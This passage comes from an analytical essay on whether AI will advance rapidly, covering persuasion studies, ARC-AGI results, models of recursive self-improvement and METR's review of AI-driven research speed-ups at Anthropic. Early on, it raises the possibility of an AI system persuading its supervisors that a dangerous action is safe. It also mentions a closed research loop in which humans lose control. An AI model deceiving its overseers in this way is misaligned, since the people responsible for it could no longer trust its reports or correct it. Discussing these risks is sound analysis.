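The prediction has not been refuted if it is read strictly. Giving away pennies is hardly acting against one's interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity voluntarily. The human persuaders also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, while the prediction allowed for teams and simple tools. An obvious test would be to try to persuade people to give away money they need, but that would be unethical.

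But the reasoning behind the prediction looks weaker. If trained people were already near the limit of persuasion, AI should not have beaten world-class debaters by 50%. The restriction to self-interest also leaves out a case that matters for control. An AI system could get its way by convincing its supervisors that a dangerous action was safe, without talking them into harming themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

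The effects did fade. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The experiments involved strangers typing to each other, so a trusted colleague speaking face to face might do better against AI. Although a single conversation may matter little in an election, it could be enough to get a dangerous action approved.

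### Research that never leaves the laboratory

Someone who expects AI to advance rapidly can accept almost all of the argument that factories and hospitals will change slowly, because an AI company that uses its own systems for research doesn't depend on them. It can try a new model on its own code the same day, without waiting for hospitals to trust it or for other firms to reorganise. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a sequence in which everyday life changes last.

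Some evidence supports the first step. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR as saying that the acceleration concerns "well-specified tasks".

In a note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI now does, Narayanan argues that AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. He argues that people would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks, and that this would limit the pace of change. He points to software teams where AI already writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also doubts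 that the feedback loop of AI improving AI can run away, and calculates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

The 2025 essay argued that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it, so the case for slow change would hold even if research sped up without limit. Narayanan (2026) is more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. This is a large exception, because people who expect rapid change predict such a break. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

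Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through an organisation's slow adoption process. A hospital might take ten years to approve an AI system for diagnosis, while a criminal could use a new AI system to attack the hospital's computers the day it came out. Kapoor and Narayanan want societies to prepare by strengthening their defences.

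Narayanan also accepts that people could lose control if AI research became a closed loop with no humans in it. He thinks regulators should target that loop, and that doing so is more workable than targeting the amount of computing power a company uses.

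## The case that present methods will fall short

People who expect a rapid rise and people who expect slow change mostly agree that AI itself will keep improving. Some researchers doubt even that, because they think language models lack something that general human ability requires. Others object that "more intelligent than humans" doesn't refer to a single quantity. These objections are independent, since someone could think language models are a dead end and still expect another method to produce superintelligence.

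### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that general intelligence needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how things will change and what an action will cause. A person, for example, can foresee that pulling a tablecloth from under a full glass will cause a spill. A language model learns mostly by predicting text, and LeCun doubts that text alone can teach it how physical things behave. His doubts don't extend to AI in general, and in 2022 he proposed a different design built around a world model.

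Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, reads LeCun's argument as a claim about learning. Mathematical results suggest that a large enough neural network could contain a world model, so the open question is whether it can learn one from text. Evidence could settle this question, and the answer might change if developers also trained models on video or simulated worlds.

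The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on unusual ones, so he wants to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. Even small error rates compound over long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never notices its mistakes, it completes a hundred steps without error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To reach 90 per cent, it could make only about one mistake in a thousand steps. People make mistakes too, but they catch many of them, so AI's performance on long tasks depends heavily on whether it can do the same.

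Current systems still make things up. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives two "hallucination" rates for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The rate was 4.2 per cent on OpenAI's internal test and 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent, on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The tests evidently measure different things, and two Stanford researchers found that OpenAI had published hardly any details of its own test. Marcus's complaint is still fair, but the fall from 92 to 51 per cent suggests that developers can reduce the problem without giving up language models.

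### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, distinguishes skill from intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. If two people speak equally good Portuguese, but one learned it in six months and the other in ten years, the first is probably better at learning languages, unless she already spoke Spanish. On this view, a company can make a model skilled by training it on enough examples, but that skill is weak evidence of how the model would cope with something new.

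Chollet once said in a podcast interview that language models were a dead end for AGI and that OpenAI had set back progress towards it by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. His ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure learning with puzzles that need almost no prior knowledge.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions of the ARC-AGI test. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle.

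ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. The player has to work out what the controls do and how to win, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, which means that at least two of the ten finished each one. It doesn't mean that a typical person would finish them all. The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h:

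level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among players who completed the level. If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, it scores 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops the AI at five times the baseline, where it would score 4 per cent. A score slightly above 100 per cent on one level can offset weaker scores on others, and later levels count for more. An overall score of 60 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the AI finished 60 per cent of the games. The first version of the rules used the second-best of the ten players as the baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

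### From 3 per cent to 100

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent on the second ARC-AGI test in May 2025, and treated scores below 5 per cent as probable noise. At the end of that year's contest, ARC Prize reported a score of 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

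Progress on the third test was even faster. ARC Prize published the latest figures in *Results* and those for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |
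| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

Astra's two scores caused a dispute because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9 per cent. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With those features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning setting at "none". As The Next Web pointed out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

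ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. In early testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University, but on another game it scored zero either way. The harness contained human insight into some games that did not carry over to the other one. OpenAI's features are different because the company didn't design them for this test and any customer can use them. Chollet had already accepted that such settings were fair if testers reported them clearly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

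The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since they all play under the same conditions. But the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the 99.9 score is the better guide to whether this kind of system can learn such games. The scores above 97 per cent in November probably also come from the makers' own settings.

### What the scores refute

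The results refute the claim that systems built on language models cannot work out the rules of an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people. With OpenAI's settings, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and an average of 51.7 per cent fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game, and acknowledges it was wrong.

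They also weaken the broad version of LeCun's argument. Astra kept compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. When researchers let it run code during a maze game, it wrote a program to model the moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened. That is a world model, though one with a very narrow scope. The games are deterministic and each has a definite way to win, so the results don't show whether a language model can learn how water pours or how a crowd moves.

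Chollet's view is harder to judge. Models trained only to predict text, without extra reasoning when they answer, still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so he was right that more text alone would not be enough. But the systems that pass the tests grew out of those models, so it is now hard to argue that investment in language models led away from the ability his tests measure.

The scores can't show that Astra learns as efficiently, in Chollet's full sense, as a person, because they count only moves in the game and leave out computing and training. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while human testers cost about $13 per attempt plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished.

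Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two tests, deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. On one Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. The creator of Witness says these results are consistent with training on games of the same type, though they can't establish what data Anthropic used.

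Passing a test that people find easy doesn't prove general ability. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made this point about o3's strong results on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports competitive scores from networks that nobody would call generally intelligent, with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and no earlier training on other data.

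ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Its remaining doubts are about open-ended problems, and it is considering how to test innovation and self-improvement. In March it argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. The game scores don't refute this. Still, sceptics who replace every beaten test with a harder one can never be proved wrong, so they should say in advance what result would change their minds.

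### A claimed proof of impossibility

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a broader objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level AI by machine learning is computationally intractable, meaning that the required resources grow astronomically as situations become more complex. If the work doubled with each extra binary digit needed to describe a situation, a situation that took 300 digits to describe would require about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

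They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program A that fits in her computer's memory and satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and ε(n) is a small margin that depends on n, the size of the situation. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, a random choice will be human-like 1 per cent of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

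The proof relies on an earlier result about the Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Someone receives data and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always tell which is true. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient method, she could run it on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. A program that beat chance would show that the perfect one existed. Her method would then solve a problem that has no efficient solution, so she can't have such a method.

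The proof's key assumption is that her method must work on data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, not just on human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof fails because of this assumption. The same reasoning would "prove" that machines can't learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, which they do well. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learning method can exploit (a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, for instance), so a proof that no method can learn from every source doesn't show that none can learn human behaviour.

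Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a reason why no method could exploit its structure. Van Rooij and colleagues say their theorem explains why AI often looks human-like in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. That pattern is real, but poor training data or weak tests could also produce it.

Even a repaired proof might not rule out superhuman AI, because the theorem is about matching what people do. A chess program that finds moves no person would consider fails to match human play, even if it wins every game.

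### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Chollet has also questioned whether intelligence can be general. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence is always tied to particular problems and surroundings. The No Free Lunch theorems seem to support him. These are mathematical proofs that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world is orderly, so one mind can be better than another across the problems that actually arise. This answers the objection from the theorems, but it doesn't show that a system that is better at one real task will also be better at others.

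The abilities of AI systems are often uneven. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, asked how a model that works on research mathematics could solve fewer than one in ten games that ordinary people can beat. The harness, the software that connects the model to the games, was part of the reason, but scores also vary widely between tests meant to measure similar things. Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

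GPT-6 Astra also improved unevenly. At its launch, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced, even though it scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3. It was better at long professional tasks but worse at banking support and scientific programming. Whether a single index rates such a model as "more intelligent" than the last one depends on how much weight each ability gets.

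The best reply is that surpassing people doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. An athlete who beats another in all ten events of a decathlon is the better athlete under any sensible points system. Likewise, AI that outdid the best people at every intellectual task would have surpassed them, however anyone weighted the tasks. The AI Futures Project's milestone of "top-expert-dominating AI" comes close to this. For many purposes the list of tasks can be shorter. AI that outdid people at everything involved in running a bank would matter to banks even if it were worse than people at writing poetry.

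The objection is stronger while AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts better than any lawyer but can't tell when a client is hiding something. Whether it is a better lawyer depends on the case, and improving its drafting won't fix that weakness.

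## Whether AI can speed up its own development

AI systems with uneven abilities could still help build their successors if they were good at AI research. Whether progress then sped up would depend on which grew faster, their help or the difficulty of the remaining problems. Economists have a simple model of these two effects, which they first used for research done by people.

### A model of the feedback loop

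Let S be the quality of AI software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure it by how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level. The training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so S rose 700-fold on this measure. Let R be research effort, meaning the amount of research that people or machines do. Then

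growth rate of S = c × R^λ / S^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves half as fast, unless research effort grows.

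While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, R can rise with S, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. In the simplest case R is proportional to S, and

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if λ exceeds β and slows down if β exceeds λ. Every doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months:

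| λ − β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.933 | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 13.9 months | 81 months |

When λ − β is 0.1, the doublings take 4 months, 3.7 months, 3.5 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 4 / (1 − 0.933), or about 60 months, so S reaches infinity after about five years in the model.

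No real process could keep accelerating like this. The hundredth doubling would have to take about three hours, but training a new system from scratch takes months, as Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Efficiency also has limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. As software approaches such limits, further research achieves less and the growth rate falls, so λ and β can't stay constant. The practical effect depends on how many doublings happen before then. Ten would make software about a thousand times better.

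### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. In the simple model, progress speeds up if the ratio is above 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated the ratio for several kinds of software. The best data, from the chess program Stockfish, gave returns of 0.825. If a chess program with these returns did its own research, it would improve more and more slowly. For example, if λ were 0.5, β would be about 0.61, and each doubling would take about 8 per cent longer than the last.

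Returns may be higher in AI research. Eth and Davidson conclude from the past rate of improvement in AI algorithms that a feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's more detailed model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also accounts for limits on how far software can improve and for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they are not independent evidence.

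Estimates of the returns to research effort are fragile. Cunningham and colleagues show that when growth is steady, the returns equal the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Published estimates of yearly improvement in software range from 2.5 times, for the first stage of training in the largest models, to 10 times, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, the low estimate gives returns of 0.83 (ln 2.5 / ln 3) and the high estimate gives 2.1, so the choice of estimate determines whether the loop speeds up or dies away. Erdil and colleagues also warn that this method probably overstated the returns substantially for computer chess.

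The philosopher David Thorstad relies heavily on diminishing returns in his case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. The history of other industries supports his argument. Steady progress in fields from farming to computer chips has required ever more research effort, according to Bloom and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite.

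This evidence shows that β is above zero, but not that it exceeds λ. Seed companies had to hire more scientists because better seeds could not do research, whereas an AI company might get the extra research from its own product. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that progress can accelerate in calendar time while each improvement takes more work, provided that more contributors work in parallel and share their results. Thorstad could still be right, because even if AI does all its own research, progress will slow down if machine researchers multiply more slowly than the problems get harder.

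### Whether computing power would hold research back

The simple model assumes that research effort grows as fast as software quality. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and better software doesn't create more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing for the final training of models. The rest went mostly to experiments and to training models it did not release.

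The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L be research labour, human or artificial, and E the computing power for experiments. A standard formula combines them:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Suppose labour and computing power both start at 1, and AI makes labour a hundred times as plentiful while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold, because extra thinking can replace most of the missing experiments. If σ is 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, and even unlimited labour would only double it. If σ is close to zero, research effort hardly changes.

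In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used AI companies' spending to try to measure σ, which is how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop progress from accelerating. Their alternative model accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments on the most advanced systems. In that model σ is near zero, so extra AI researchers would achieve little without extra chips. The two models produce opposite results partly because the data on computing and wages are poor.

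The disagreement depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers can test thousands of ideas with little computing power. If many techniques work only at full size, each test takes a large share of the company's chips. Eth and Davidson think researchers could find ways around both long training times and experiments that need many chips. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that such workarounds would be enough.

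Human labour can be a bottleneck too. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work on a project instantly, and people do the remaining 20 per cent at their usual speed. The project goes at most five times as fast, and making the AI cheaper wouldn't help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better technology. Better technology lets the same chips do more AI research, but it relieves this bottleneck only by shrinking the share of tasks that require people.

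Better AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and the extra computing power helps to produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. This feedback loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, because someone has to build the chip factories, data centres and power stations.

### What METR found at Anthropic

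The most direct evidence about a real company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

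METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The data include three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi notes that an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7 times.

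METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and on confidential data. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range reflects the uncertainty of METR's staff and is not a statistical confidence interval. The staff did not all agree, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

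METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

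Most of this help comes from AI working as an assistant. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* quotes a researcher who credits some promising discoveries to the ease of giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones work. The timing also supports this, since the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish in early 2026, but by August it did about a quarter under human supervision.

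The staff polls, taken informally on Slack, a workplace messaging service, are much weaker evidence. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) warned that developers' own estimates of such gains can be quite unreliable. Its experiment, reported in February, compared how long software developers took on tasks with and without AI. Among 47 newly recruited developers, the effect was only about 4 per cent, too small to distinguish from none. METR thought the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment was missing some of the developers and tasks that AI helped most.

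METR saw no sign that a lack of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.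 The risk of helping other companies go faster is a serious reason to withhold the details if the acceleration is real, but withholding them means that the public has to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

Outsiders can examine the benchmark scores, and they have found reasons to think the acceleration is smaller. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this jump, he gets an acceleration of about 1.4, according to 80,000 Hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had also suggested that a jump in computing power could explain the model's results, and that later models might return to a slower pace. METR's finding about training compute seems to contradict this, but readers can't see the details.

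METR also got a figure of 1.4, using a different method, when it included models from all developers. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, making the recent rise look steeper than it was. It might also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison would understate its recent progress.

These objections lower the estimate but still leave some acceleration, and 1.4 is within the range that METR considers plausible. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but said he ended up convinced. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the benchmark scores. This doesn't help readers much, because they can see the scores but not the stronger evidence.

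### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had published several measurements of its own before METR's report. They vary widely because they measure different things:

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Staff estimates of how much Mythos Preview, a version of Mythos, raised their output (median) | 4 times |
| April | Speed-up of training code by Mythos Preview in a recurring test | 52 times |
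| April to June | Code per engineer, compared with the period before coding agents | 8 times |
| August | Overall speed-up of research | Less than 2 times |

Results on a single task can be misleading. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster, and the result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times. Anthropic's training as a whole did not become 52 times faster. Tom's Hardware notes that such figures were self-reported and unaudited, and appeared days after Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public.

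Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the amount of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded from the increase in code that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR, where he works, disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

The staff survey had 130 respondents, The Decoder reports, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was a little smaller than their median estimate. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research says a literal fourfold gain would mean AI was as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the normal speed. Redwood considered this very unlikely. If a programmer spends half her week writing code and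 AI makes only that part four times as fast, her overall output would be just 1.6 times what it was.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

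The August risk report matters more, because Anthropic had said in advance that it would take stronger security measures if AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. The public version said that research was significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

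METR said Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of its AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An author could honestly describe 1.97 as "less than 2", but readers would hardly guess from this that the company was so close to its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

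Anthropic has since changed its position. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says in its latest filing for the share sale that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### Why a doubled pace is not yet a self-sustaining loop

A loop sustains itself if better AI keeps speeding up progress even when nobody adds more people, chips or other outside inputs. METR's estimate compares the pace in two periods. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. If AI has sped up coding once and can't speed it up much further, the company may gain 20 points in each of the next two years. If the loop sustains itself, the company may gain 30 and then 45. Both cases are consistent with the gains so far, and an interval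 of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the pace is still rising.

Anthropic's outside inputs also changed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies had been doubling or tripling every year. To show that the loop sustains itself, researchers would have to separate AI's contribution from these other sources of growth.

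The productivity figures matter in the feedback model because, for a given increase in the pace of progress, a smaller rise in staff productivity implies stronger feedback. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that AI's help doubled the pace of progress and nothing else changed. If staff really became 12 times as productive, λ would be only 0.28, since 12^0.28 is about 2, and the loop would speed up only if β were below 0.28. If they really became three times as productive, λ would be 0.63, and the loop could overcome much steeper diminishing returns.

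Cunningham and colleagues tested the condition with a more general version of the model. They multiplied three quantities: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI's ability, and the response of AI's ability to better software. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. Using Epoch AI's capabilities index, they calculated that this would require each one-point rise in AI's ability to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the increase has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly fourfold increase required.

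On these figures, the response would have to be about 1.7 times as strong. Naam calculates that the feedback would have to become five to ten times stronger, which is a much higher threshold. The 9 per cent figure comes from gains that engineers reported, and if they exaggerated, the true response is weaker. But Cunningham and colleagues also find ample evidence that the response has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future. They published in September, before METR's assessment. The paper and the assessment are not fully independent, because Cunningham works at METR, which helped to fund the paper.

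METR's finding fits both a self-sustaining loop and a temporary spurt, since either would begin with an acceleration that comes mainly from AI. It should still make a self-sustaining loop seem more likely than before, because there would be no loop if AI hardly affected the pace of research.

Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely because AI will help with some parts of building a model more than others. Suppose a training run has two essential parts that cost $50 million each. If AI cuts one part to $1 million, the run costs $51 million and efficiency almost doubles. Cutting that part further, to $100,000, would save less than 2 per cent of the remaining total. Progress would stall until AI could also improve the expensive part.

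An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving as much at other work. AI would still be speeding up its own development, but the economy might change little.

Better data could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research.

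## Whether test results carry over to ordinary work

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. Most jobs include a lot of work that isn't well specified, so a model could improve quickly on tests without becoming much better at those jobs.

### Why tests favour AI

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that most AI tests use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Workplace tasks often depend on other tasks or on what colleagues want. The goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good.

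One of METR's test tasks is to make a Python program run faster by using a graphics chip, which takes a human specialist about eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The worker has the program from the start and can time it to measure the improvement. By contrast, a school administrator drawing up next year's timetable may not know all the requirements. The head of science may want double lessons but not have told anyone, and the deputy head may have promised two part-time teachers the same Friday off. A computer can check that no teacher is in two rooms at once, but the school may not find out until November whether the timetable works.

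Tasks that a computer can mark are also the easiest to train on, so a test made up of them probably shows AI at its best.

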